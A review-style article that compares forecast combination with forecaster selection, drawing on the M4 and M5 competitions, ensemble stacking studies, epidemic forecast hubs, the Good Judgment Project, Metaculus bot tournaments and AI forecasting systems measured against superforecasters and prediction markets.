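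Ankile and Krange (2022) list the M4 scores in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*. M4's loss averages two error measures, each divided by the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season. A score of 1 is as good as the naive forecast.

| Method | Loss | Place in M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.821 | 1 |
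| FFORMA | 0.838 | 2 |
| Statistical methods weighted by past accuracy | 0.841 | 3 |
| Theta, the best single method | 0.897 | 18 |
| Simple average | 1.040 | 39 |

FFORMA's pool included Theta, a statistical method that had won the previous M competition. FFORMA's loss was 6.6% lower than that of Theta, the best single method, so its regret was negative. The simple average in the table did worse than the naive forecast. The competition's own benchmark was also a simple average and did much better, but it combined three good methods rather than a mixed pool.

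Ankile and Krange also calculated how much hindsight would have improved the forecasts for each series. They measured the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the absolute error by the typical error of a naive forecast on the series' own past. FFORMA scored 1.551. Picking the best of its nine methods for each series would have scored 1.053, and the best mix for each series would have scored 0.944. Another passage of the same paper gives 1.077 for the best mix, so the size of its gap to FFORMA is uncertain. The best mix put all the weight on one method for only 34% of the series. Much of the gap must be luck, because a quarterly series in M4 had only eight outcomes to forecast.

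### The M5 competition

The M5 competition, held in 2020, used 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart, from the company's total sales down to single products in single stores. Its 5,507 teams all forecast the same 28 days (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The loss was a scaled squared error that gave more weight to products with higher dollar sales. The best of the organizers' 24 benchmarks used exponential smoothing to forecast sales of each product in each store, then added up those forecasts to get the totals.

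| Place | Method | Combination | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision trees | Equal-weight average of 6 models per series | 0.520 |
| 2 | Decision trees, adjusted with a neural network's forecasts of larger totals | Equal-weight average of 5 models per series | 0.528 |
| 3 | Neural networks | Equal-weight average of 43 | 0.536 |
| 4 | Decision trees, with a separate model for each store and week | None | 0.536 |
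| 5 | Decision trees, with a separate model for each department | None | 0.536 |
| | Best benchmark | None | 0.67 |

The top three entries were all equal-weight averages, but two uncombined methods came within 3% of the winner. Most of the improvement over the benchmark came from training on many products at once and from using prices, promotions and holidays. Averaging may have added the last few percent. Only 17 of the top 50 teams described their methods, which makes it hard to say more. Nine of those 17 used simple combinations, but it is unknown how many of the other 33 did.

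The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, came first on only 4 of the 12 levels of detail, but he won because he forecast well at all of them. On the three most detailed levels he ranked between 11th and 13th of the top 50, while the runner-up, who also came first on four levels, ranked 48th or 49th.

The contest also showed how hard it is to choose among one's own forecasts. Teams could submit several versions, but had to pick one for the final score before seeing the outcomes. With the versions they picked, 415 teams beat the best benchmark, but 672 would have if every team had picked its best version. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that misleading results on earlier data caused many of these mistakes. Luck must also explain part of the difference.

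The winner had tested his models on the last four 28-day periods of available data and compared their average error and how much it varied. One type of model was more accurate on average and the other was more stable, so before the outcomes were public he averaged their forecasts instead of choosing one. Still, the final score came from a single 28-day period in which the sales of many products moved together, so the order of the top few teams could easily have been different in another month.

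### Pretrained models overtake statistical ensembles

These results are out of date in one respect, because the best single models have improved. In M4, all six pure machine learning entries were less accurate than the combination benchmark, and only one beat a naive forecast. Machine learning methods took all the top places in M5. Since then, time series foundation models have become more accurate than the older statistical ensembles, even without training on the series they forecast.

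Makridakis and colleagues note that a simple ensemble, the median of four statistical methods, was about as accurate as the top two entries in M4. But in *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, all the pretrained models were substantially more accurate than SCUM, a statistical ensemble of this kind. The table uses figures from *TabPFN-3* (2026) to show the percentage by which each method reduced loss compared with a forecast that repeats the previous season.

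| Method | Reduction in loss, forecasts of ranges | Reduction in loss, single-number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, a single pretrained model | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex, a single pretrained model | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| Statistical ensemble | 20.2% | 15.7% |

Chronos-2's loss was about 34% lower than the ensemble's when forecasting ranges and about 23% lower when forecasting single numbers. The ensemble failed to run on 11 of the 100 tasks, which may have raised its loss, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. A more useful question now is whether an ensemble that includes the new models can beat the best of them.

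### Choosing among ensemble methods

Stacking trains a second model to combine the forecasts of several other models. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series in total. The forecasts came from 11 models, including statistical methods, neural networks, decision trees and one pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt.

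No stacker was best on every dataset, so anyone who uses stacking has to decide which stacker to trust. This is the original problem again, one level up, with ensemble methods in place of forecasters. Bosch and colleagues dealt with it by combining the stackers too:

1. Hold back the last five forecast windows of each series. Train the 11 members on the data before each window and record their forecasts.
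2. Train 14 different stackers on the first four windows, using the members' forecasts as inputs and the outcomes as targets.
3. Use the stackers' forecasts for the fifth window to set a weight for each stacker.
4. Train the stackers again on all five windows, and combine their forecasts of the future with the weights from step 3.

The third step matters because a stacker performs better on its training data than on new data. The table shows each method's loss relative to the median of the 11 forecasts, averaged over the datasets. The middle two columns are for forecasts of ranges.

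| Method | Relative loss, ranges | Average rank of 8 | Datasets won | Relative loss, single numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all members | 1.000 | 5.92 | 3 | 1.000 |
| Select the member with the best record | 1.001 | 5.43 | 9 | 1.026 |
| Weights from each member's past loss | 0.963 | 4.60 | 3 | 0.989 |
| Members added one at a time | 0.952 | 3.92 | 4 | 0.975 |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 3.62 | 3 | 0.975 |
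| Nonlinear stacker | 1.011 | 5.43 | 4 | 1.033 |
| Select one of the 14 stackers | 0.973 | 4.27 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Combine the 14 stackers | 0.945 | 2.81 | 20 | 0.954 |

Selecting the member with the best record ranked first on more datasets than any other single-layer method, but its average loss was no better than the median's. The linear stacker ranked first on only 3 datasets but had the second-best average rank. Selection does very well when it picks the right model and badly otherwise, while a good ensemble is rarely far behind the best method.

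Selecting one of the 14 stackers by its record on the last window also did worse than combining them, by about 3% on ranges and 1% on single numbers. The extra layer improved on the linear stacker slightly for ranges (0.945 against 0.947) and more for single numbers (0.954 against 0.975). It took a median of 721 seconds to train, compared with 11 for the linear stacker. On 39 of the 50 datasets, most stackers were within 20% of the best method, and the combination usually came first or second. On the other 11, where the stackers differed much more, it tended to do poorly, perhaps because one window was too little data to show which stackers to avoid.

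Learned weights beat plain averages in this study, contrary to the usual forecast combination puzzle, and a likely reason is the amount of data. A typical dataset in the study has 200 series and a forecast length of 48 steps, so five windows give 48,000 past outcomes. These outcomes are not independent, but there are far more of them than the few dozen quarters used in most of the economic studies.

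Choosing between ensemble methods is harder when each series is treated separately. In *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues (2021) tested nine single methods and more than 50 ensemble variants on about 16,000 series, mostly from the M competitions. Measured by percentage error, an ensemble was the best method on 71.3% of the series and a single method on 28.7%.

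The ensembles' wins are weaker evidence for combining than they appear, because there were far more ensembles than single methods. If every method had been equally likely to win, ensembles would have won about 86% of the time. The three methods with the most wins were single methods. An equal-weight average of four statistical methods was rarely the best method for a series, ranking in the bottom quarter by number of wins, but it had the best average rank and was the safest choice overall.

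Gastinger and colleagues also found that learned weights do not always transfer to new kinds of data. FFORMA was in the group of methods with the best average ranks on the M3 and M4 series. On the M5 series it had the 50th-best average rank, while a plain average of three statistical methods was in the leading group. Gastinger and colleagues suspect that FFORMA did badly there because its weights came from M4 data.

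They then trained classifiers to predict, from a series' features, which ensembles would do well on it. On 1,632 new series, the classifiers did better than choosing ensembles at random or by overall rank. When they chose about 11 ensembles per series, the best of those had an average rank of about 7.5, but identifying it takes hindsight. When they chose fewer than two per series, the average rank was above 25, while the equal-weight average of four methods had ranked about 23rd in the main test. The comparison is rough because the two ranks come from different sets of series, but it provides no evidence that a single ensemble picked by the classifiers would beat a fixed average.

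### Ensembles of pretrained models on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length, covering over 144,000 series. Its leaderboard ranks the entries on each combination and averages the ranks. In mid-September 2026, the top entry used Synapse, the system by Das and colleagues that weights pretrained models by their recent accuracy. The *Toto 2.0* team (2026) also entered an ensemble with learned weights for each forecast window, alongside a single model trained further on the benchmark's training data.

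In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) describe the entry that placed third out of 130. For each of the 97 combinations, the entry uses a fixed choice of models, often an equal-weight average of two or three. Thierry and Rochet trained many of these models further on similar data, and they made every choice by backtests on the training data. The table gives the mean rank on the mean absolute scaled error, where lower is better.

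| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| TW3Cast | 19.4 |
| Best of six pool members, used for everything | 33.8 |
| Backtest selection for each combination | 38.0 |
| Weakest pool member, used for everything | 58.4 |

Backtest selection here means using the pool member that did best on past data for each combination, or an average of two members when that was almost as good. Although it could choose a different model for each dataset, it did worse than the single member that was best on the leaderboard, so its regret against the best forecaster in hindsight was positive. However, on the 27 combinations where TW3Cast relied on this selection, it had a better mean rank than the best member, 19.8 against 28.1.

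On the other 70 combinations, TW3Cast's specialists and averages beat backtest selection 69 times, but the median improvement in loss was only 2.0%. The 130 entries are so close together that a 2% gain can move a method up many places. Thierry and Rochet trained new models and also averaged them, and their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Another benchmark was the best of the six pool members for each combination, chosen in hindsight. TW3Cast beat this benchmark on 37 of the 97 combinations and was more than 10% worse on 30. It could beat the benchmark because it also used averages and newly trained models, which were not among the benchmark's choices.

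### The European Central Bank's survey

Economists have much less data to learn weights from. The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1999. Each quarter it collects dozens of forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth in gross domestic product in the euro area. Members join, leave and skip rounds, so many have short, patchy records.

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining Expert Forecasts*, tested whether other ways of combining the forecasts in this survey could beat their simple average. They tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, regression weights, weights shrunk towards equality, and principal components, which summarize many forecasts in a few common patterns. At each date they set the weights using only earlier data, so they compared the simple average with methods that a person could have used at the time, not with the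 best individual forecaster in hindsight.

For growth and unemployment, few of these methods beat the simple average, but there was more evidence of improvement for inflation. After using White's reality check to allow for the number of methods they tried, however, Genre and colleagues concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would last.

The short record explains much of this. The survey had run for fewer than 60 rounds when the paper came out. By Elliott and Liao's rule of thumb, estimating weights for 30 forecasters from 50 quarters would raise the loss by about 58%, while perfect weights would rarely lower it by even a tenth as much. Shrinking and trimming reduce this increase, but they also bring the forecast closer to the simple average, which leaves little room to improve on it.

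### COVID-19

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020, when no forecaster had a track record with the disease. Each week, research groups submitted forecasts in a common format, and the hub combined them into an ensemble forecast, which it published before the outcomes were known. At first, the ensemble averaged the forecasts at each quantile (such as the level that deaths had a 10% chance of staying below). From late July 2020 it took the median instead, which limits the effect of a single extreme forecast.

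Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, compared this ensemble with 27 individual models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. They used the weighted interval score, which penalizes forecasts for wide ranges and for outcomes outside those ranges. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate across states and weeks. About two thirds of the individual models beat a simple baseline, and their accuracy varied widely over time and between places.

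The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than some of the individual models. This is normal for a median of dozens of forecasts, because some member is usually closer to the outcome. But the ensemble was in the better half of the field more reliably than any member. Someone choosing one model in 2020 would have had to pick one that would stay accurate, with almost no record to judge by.

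Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, tested whether weighting models by their recent accuracy would have improved the combined forecasts. This was difficult because the ranking of the models kept changing and some forecasts occasionally didn't match the reported data, for instance when a model mishandled a change in reporting. They recommended the equal-weight median as a robust choice for public health officials, though trained weights could also help where some forecasters had a stable record of doing well.

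*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021. Ensembles beat the other approaches overall but did worst when the epidemic changed direction, and even the most accurate forecasts were unreliable when cases rose or fell quickly. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half.

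An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If every model assumes that next week will resemble the last few, they will all be too low at the start of a wave. An average can also flatten a peak when the members predict it for different weeks. Suppose one model predicts 600, 1,000, 600 and 300 hospital admissions over the next four weeks, and another predicts 300, 600, 1,000 and 600. Their average is 450, 800, 800 and 450. Both models predict a peak of 1,000, but the average never exceeds 800. If either model is right, a hospital that plans its beds by the average will have too few in the peak week.

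### Influenza

In influenza forecasting, weights trained on past seasons have beaten a simple average. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a forecasting challenge called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes an ensemble of 21 models that four teams built for the 2017–18 season. The teams used stacking to choose the weights that would have given the best forecasts in earlier seasons, and fixed those weights before the 2017–18 season began.

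On average, the ensemble did better than each of its 21 members, so it had negative regret against the best single model in hindsight. It also beat the CDC's simple average of all the models in the challenge and came second overall among the entries from 22 teams. The season was a hard test because it was one of the largest in 15 years, but it was only one season, and other weights might have done better in a different winter.

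Later results were less favourable. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) used the weighted interval score to assess weekly forecasts of hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. The 2021–22 season was the first in which the models forecast hospital admissions, so they had little past data.

| Season | Models that beat the baseline | Place of the FluSight ensemble |
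|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 5th |

The ensemble had positive regret against the best model in both seasons. It was still a good choice in advance, particularly in 2021–22, when a model picked at random had about a one in four chance of beating the baseline. In 2022–23 there were more good models, and the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary pick was smaller. The ensemble was less accurate at longer horizons and when admissions changed quickly.

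### Ensembles tuned after the outcomes

These comparisons could favour ensembles if researchers try many versions and publish the one that scored best. Ankile and Krange, for example, extended FFORMA to 14 methods and scored 0.830 on the M4 test data, which would have taken second place. But they did this after the M4 outcomes were public, so they could borrow ideas from the entries that had scored best. Their lead over FFORMA was only 0.008, and a statistical test of that lead cannot account for what they had already learned from the contest.

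The studies differ in how much they settled before they saw the outcomes.

| Study | Settled in advance | Room left for hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| M4 and M5 | Every team's forecasts | The winner comes from a large field and may have been lucky |
| Bosch and colleagues | The 14 stackers and the way to combine them | The best version of each rival type, chosen by its test results |
| Gastinger and colleagues | Weights from each series' past | Weak versions dropped after preliminary tests |
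| Thierry and Rochet | The table of models, from backtests on training data | The benchmark's test data are public |
| Genre and colleagues | Weights at each date, from earlier data | Many methods tried, with a correction for this |
| COVID-19 Forecast Hub | The ensemble's forecasts, published weekly | Almost none, although the method changed in July 2020 |
| FluSight, 2017–18 | The weights, before the season began | Almost none for that season |

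Bosch and colleagues compared their one way of combining stackers with the best of 18 linear stackers, which they chose by its results on the test data. This use of hindsight favored the linear stackers. The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from M4, M5 and the epidemic hubs, where nobody could adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

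## Evidence from forecasts of world events by people and AI systems

Most questions about world events, unlike a retailer's daily sales, have no history on which to test a method. In early 2026, for example, contestants had to estimate how likely OpenAI, which had never filed for a stock market listing, was to do so before March 15. A forecaster's record on such questions covers unrelated events, some far easier to predict than others.

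Raw losses are hard to compare when people answer different questions. Someone with an average squared error of 0.20 on ten hard questions may be a better forecaster than someone who averages 0.02 on ten questions whose outcomes are nearly certain. Organizers therefore compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question.

The records are also short and incomplete. People skip many questions, improve with practice and wait weeks or months to learn the outcomes. AI systems change whenever their makers switch to a newer model. Relying on one past winner is therefore risky. But these forecasters differ a lot in skill, and a simple average gives the many weak ones as much weight as the strong ones.

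### How long the best forecasters stay ahead

Much of the evidence about people comes from the Good Judgment Project. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university groups forecast geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won with the help of thousands of volunteers. Each season it put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of their own. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, their combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%.

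Picking the top 2% of thousands of forecasters risks picking the luckiest, another case of the optimizer's curse. If luck explained the whole ranking, the chosen forecasters would fall back to average in the next season. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 990 forecasters' accuracy in one season of the tournament correlated with their accuracy in the next at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three pairs of seasons.

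With a correlation of 0.70, someone who finished two standard deviations above average in one season should finish about 1.4 standard deviations above average in the next, so most of the lead reflects skill. If skill stays the same and both seasons are equally noisy, this correlation is the λ in the formula for shrinking records, so a full season's record needs only moderate shrinking.

This correlation probably overstates how persistent skill is. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's average accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered, so part of the correlation comes from people's habit of answering many questions or few.

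Past accuracy is also a weak predictor of how well any single forecast will do. Its correlation with how far one forecast beat the crowd was only 0.13, because a single yes/no outcome depends so much on chance.

### Polls against prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. A prediction poll asks each person for a probability and combines the answers by a formula. In a market, trading sets the weights, since a trader with more confidence or more money can move the price further.

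*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 study by Pavel Atanasov and others, compared prediction markets with prediction polls in the Good Judgment Project. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls, and they forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some poll members worked alone and others worked in teams of up to 15 people, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. The comparison excluded superforecasters.

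In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But the order changed when the researchers combined the team polls with a formula that made three adjustments:

- It gave old forecasts less weight, because people had made them with less information.
- It gave more weight to people with better records.
- It recalibrated the result, which corrects the timidity of averaged probabilities in the same way as extremizing.

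The team polls then beat the market. Their advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

In the economic surveys, learned weights rarely beat the plain average. Weighting had more potential to help in the tournament, because its forecasters differed widely in skill and the differences lasted. But the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed, since the formula made all three adjustments together and the team members could also share information.

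A later study, *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), compared small groups of superforecasters with crowds of ordinary forecasters three times as large, in both markets and team polls. The small groups were more accurate in both systems. Markets and polls were statistically tied, so who was forecasting mattered much more than how the system combined their forecasts.

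Atanasov and colleagues expected markets to be worse than polls at identifying skilled forecasters, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's profit. Market earnings did predict the next season's earnings less reliably than poll scores predicted the next season's scores. Yet the top 2% of traders did as well as the top 2% of poll members when both groups later answered polls, so either kind of record was good enough for picking the very best forecasters.

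Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with participants' stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone, so the prices did not reflect everything the participants knew.

### Ten forecasts or all thirty

Karvetski and colleagues tested selecting against averaging more directly. For each question they took the first thirty forecasts, if these arrived within two weeks of its opening. They compared the mean and median of all thirty with the mean and median of the best twenty or the best ten. One way they picked the best was to rank the forecasters by their accuracy in the previous season.

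Another approach was to judge the forecasters' written explanations, which could help when a forecaster has no track record. A language model scored each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past data or oversimplifying a complicated situation. A regression trained on the previous season then combined these scores into a single measure of quality.

The median of all thirty forecasts was generally more accurate than the mean, so it was harder to improve on. The clearest gains came from selecting forecasters by past accuracy or by the average quality of their explanations. Selecting single forecasts by the quality of their explanations hardly helped, although explanation quality was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16. Karvetski and colleagues found that the scores identify poor forecasts better than excellent ones, and the median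 already gives poor forecasts little influence.

Of the two rankings that worked best, only past accuracy was fully available at the time. Each forecaster's explanation score was an average over their explanations from the whole current season, including some they wrote after the question being forecast. The score used no outcomes from that season, but someone choosing forecasters in the first month could not have calculated it.

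People are not very good at judging explanations. In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated how useful each explanation was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length, which was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy, so someone who chose an adviser by the most impressive explanation could easily choose the longest one. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's scores on the same explanations.

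### Ranking bots and then averaging them

AI systems now enter similar contests. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval for bots, AI systems that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on its site, answered 99 of the same questions.

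Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 questions and combined the top ten into a team. The team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities for yes/no questions and the average of their probability distributions for quantities. The ten professionals formed a team in the same way. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

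Some bots skipped questions, so Metaculus ranked the bots by the sum of their peer scores. A peer score compares a bot's forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and zero means average. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, just like an average forecast, so a bot can't win with a few lucky answers. On the full set of questions, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions.

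#### What the score means

To compare the two teams, Metaculus used a head-to-head score. On each question it is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that occurred. For quantities, b and p are probability densities. The score is therefore the professionals' log loss minus the bots' log loss, multiplied by 100. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

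Suppose the bots forecast a probability of 0.76 and the professionals forecast 0.80. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.76/0.80), or −5.1. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.24/0.20), or +18.2. The more cautious forecaster usually loses a little and sometimes gains a lot. This happened in the spring tournament, where the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

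#### The spring results

The top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 per question against the professionals, meaning it gave the actual outcomes about 4% less probability than they did, as a geometric average. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and Metaculus's main result, for the team of ten, was −1.25. Adding more than ten bots lowered the score, which levelled off at around 50 bots.

The team of four had the best score, but choosing that size would be another hindsight choice, because Metaculus learned this only by comparing the sizes afterwards. Metaculus considers the differences among the first ten sizes too noisy to rank. It had already used a team of the top ten in its main comparison, so the size of ten did not come from this search.

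The comparison with the professionals is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the team of ten ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points for the score on a single question. With that much variation, a test of 99 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, by the same formula that gave 1,760 for two close forecasters.

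Metaculus chose the team without using the outcomes of the 99 questions, so luck on those questions did not influence the choice. But the questions used to rank the bots ran during the same months, so the ranking could not have been finished when the first of the 99 opened. The test shows that a ranking carries over to other questions from the same season. In practice, someone would have to rank the bots on one season and rely on that ranking in the next, when some of the bots would have changed.

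The bots' scores were too imprecise to identify a single best bot. Across all 297 questions, the top ten bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide on average. Averaging seems to have helped the bots catch up with the professionals. On the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, yet the bot team and the professional team scored nearly the same. The professionals' discussions may have made their errors more alike, so that taking their median cancelled less of the error.

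#### Why more bots made the team worse

Shared errors can make a large team worse than a small one. The table shows a simple calculation with 173 forecasters, ten strong and 163 weak, whose errors are unbiased and have the same correlation between every pair. Each strong forecaster has an expected squared error of 1, and each weak one has 2.

| Correlation between errors | One strong forecaster | Average of the ten strong | Average of all 173 |
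|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.55 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging everyone is much worse than using a single strong forecaster. The bots' errors are probably closer to this case than to unrelated errors, though Metaculus did not measure their correlation. The ten highest-ranked non-Metaculus bots in Metaculus's survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final ensembles, and nine used GPT-5.4.

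The full field also contained many near copies. Metaculus ran 65 of the bots, all with the same basic prompt but different models or ways of searching for news. Eleven used DeepSeek-R1. A median of all the bots therefore counted some approaches many times, however well they did.

#### The summer results

The pattern held in the next tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the top ten bots scored −0.26 against a team of ten professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. A score of −12.08 means the full team gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

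The table shows the bot team's score in every season for which Metaculus published a comparison with professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about zero in the middle (p = 0.935) |

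The gap narrowed sharply between 2025 and 2026, but the change from spring to summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.784). The professionals' lead over individual bots also shrank, with only four of the ten beating every bot in the summer.

### Combining an AI system with the market

Averaging also helps within a single AI system. The idea dates back at least to 2024, when Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of different language models into a "silicon crowd". *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Ten AI agents each search the news and forecast the same question independently. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and searches further to settle these. If it isn't confident in its revised forecast, the system uses the plain average of the ten. The last step extremizes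 the result, moving it further from 50%, by a fixed amount that doesn't have to be estimated.

They compared ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One forecast, in two separate tests | 0.1182 and 0.1199 |
| An AI model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| An AI model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
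| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Supervisor, then extremizing | 0.1076 |

Asking a model to pick the best forecast was barely better than choosing one at random. Alur and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor beat the average because it searched for new information, while the other two AI judges only weighed the existing forecasts. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, which was statistically indistinguishable from the full system's score.

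Markets with plenty of trading were harder to beat. Alur and colleagues collected 322 questions about politics, economics and technology on which people had traded at least 5,000 contracts. They sampled each question at five dates, which gave 1,610 forecasts.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| 0.67 on the market, 0.33 on the AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

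The combination beat the market by about 4%, though the system alone did worse than the market. By the spread identity, the combination's loss equals the weighted mean of the two losses, 0.116, minus the spread, which must therefore be about 0.010. With these weights, a spread of that size means the system and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points. Equal weights would have scored about 0.107 by the same arithmetic, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the best weights. Dana and colleagues' human forecasters had likewise added information to market prices.

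Combining forecasts does not always help. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, where lower is better. The learned combination of the two scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The 76 questions were too few to estimate the market price's weight precisely.

These were mostly backtests, which are hard to run properly when the AI system can search the web. A page from before the event may contain a later update that reveals the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained some later information. Removing every suspicious forecast, or replacing it with 0.5, changed the loss by less than 0.6%. In a live test, where no leak was possible, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed by then, too few to show which was better.

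### A frozen human benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, gathers recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final forecast. The test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with a tie but also with a small gap in either direction.

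The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Since then, it has used a statistical method to estimate how superforecasters would compare with newer AI systems on different questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected to the comparison. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment also argued that many of the benchmark's questions are unlike the ones decision makers ask, and that some AI systems may mostly copy the market prices they see. An earlier test found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices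 it was shown.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main point is sound. A team that confers and updates its forecasts would probably have been harder to match, since the project's experiments found teams more accurate than individuals. The objection applies less to FutureEval, where professionals discussed fresh questions in every season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true until 2025. The 2026 results, which Metaculus published later, show hardly any gap. They cover only short-term questions, so they don't show how professionals and AI systems compare on events a year or more away.

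Forecasters may simply copy the market price when a question comes with one. *The Copier Line*, a blog post by Dominus (2026), compared ForecastBench's entries with the prices they had received. Of the 527 entries tested by 11 August 2026, none beat the price by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Repeating the price would have scored better than 442 of the entries.

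### Selecting a small group first

The evidence from both people and bots supports selecting a small group of forecasters by their record on one set of questions and averaging their forecasts on another. This worked for superforecasters, for the best ten or twenty of thirty forecasts, and for the top ten bots. Selection removes the many weak forecasters, who can be identified fairly reliably from their records. Averaging the rest avoids having to pick the best one, which usually can't be done from records.

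The size of the group should be chosen before the test. Metaculus's results suggest that groups of two to ten bots work about equally well, but a larger group may be needed when the record covers a few dozen questions. The records also have to account for question difficulty and skipped questions, for instance by using peer scores.

One could instead learn a weight for every bot, but the guarantees are too weak for such short records. On Metaculus's scale, a Bayesian mixture of all 173 bots could lose up to 5.2 points per question to the best bot over 99 questions, which is more than the top-ranked bot lost to the professionals. For ten bots the limit is 2.3 points. FutureEval opened a new question every two hours and many outcomes came weeks later, and this delay would raise both limits.

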